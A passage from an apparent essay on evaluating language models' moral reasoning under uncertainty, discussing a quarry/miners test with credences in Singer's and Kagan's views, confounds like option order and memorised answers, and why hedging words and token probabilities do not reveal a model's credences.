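Training the model on reasoning that led to correct verdicts raised its score from 58.8 to 62.8 out of 100. But a similarly trained Gemma model gave more clear-cut answers on another dataset, including on questions where the right answer was ambiguous. The characters' values have no numerical weights, so the design can show that a model ignores a value but can't locate a switching point.

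### What could spoil the test

A model might ignore the credence in the prompt. If it blocks Shaft A at every step, it may be biased towards giraffes or the first option listed, or it may be protecting the worse-off view. The two ends of the scale help show whether it is using the credences. At p = 1 the rescuer is certain of Singer's view, so every rule that uses credences recommends Shaft B, and a model that still blocks Shaft A isn't following any of them. Shuffling the options would reduce the influence of their order, and calling the theories "View 1" and "View 2" would reduce the influence of what the model has learned about Singer and Kagan.

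The model might also recognise the miners puzzle, which philosophers have discussed widely and usually take to show that the rescuer should block neither shaft. If it has memorised this answer, it might repeat it at the quarry whatever the numbers are. The tester can check by lowering the scores for blocking neither to 9 and 4. MEC then never recommends blocking neither, and switches directly from Shaft A to Shaft B at 1/3. Using new animals, new numbers and a setting other than a mine would also help.

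A prompt with probabilities and scores looks like a homework exercise. The model may multiply and add just because it was given numbers, which shows that it can calculate expected values but not that it weighs moral views this way in ordinary use. Running the test twice would be more informative, once with explicit numbers and once as an agent's task in which the user's doubts come up in passing. Describing the doubts in words such as "fairly sure" would be more realistic but would make the switching points less precise.

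#### Hedging words and probabilities are not credences

These tests show what a model does with a credence somebody gives it. Finding out what credences the model itself has, if any, is harder.

One way to test how a model handles disagreement is to measure the tone of its explanations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count words such as "clearly" and "certainly", subtract the number of words such as "perhaps" and "seems", and divide by length. This score measures how tentative an explanation sounds, but a model could write "perhaps" in every answer because raters liked the modesty, and still reach the same verdict 15 times out of 15.

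Token probabilities are also an unreliable measure of a model's uncertainty between moral theories. A model that maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC) puts nearly all its probability on one option even when it divides its credence between theories, and a model that says euthanasia is permissible 60% of the time may just be reproducing the proportions in its training data.

A tester who asks the model for a number can at least check the answer. Suppose the answer is 40% credence in Singer's view. The tester can remove the credence from the quarry prompt and compare the model's choices with those it makes when the prompt supplies 40%. A mismatch would show that the stated number doesn't guide the model's actions.

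A match would be weaker evidence, because choices depend on the combination of credence and exchange rate. A model with 40% credence in Singer's view that takes Kagan's scores as they are will make the same choices between the shafts as a model with 57% credence that doubles Kagan's scores, so we couldn't distinguish the two however many of these choices we observed.
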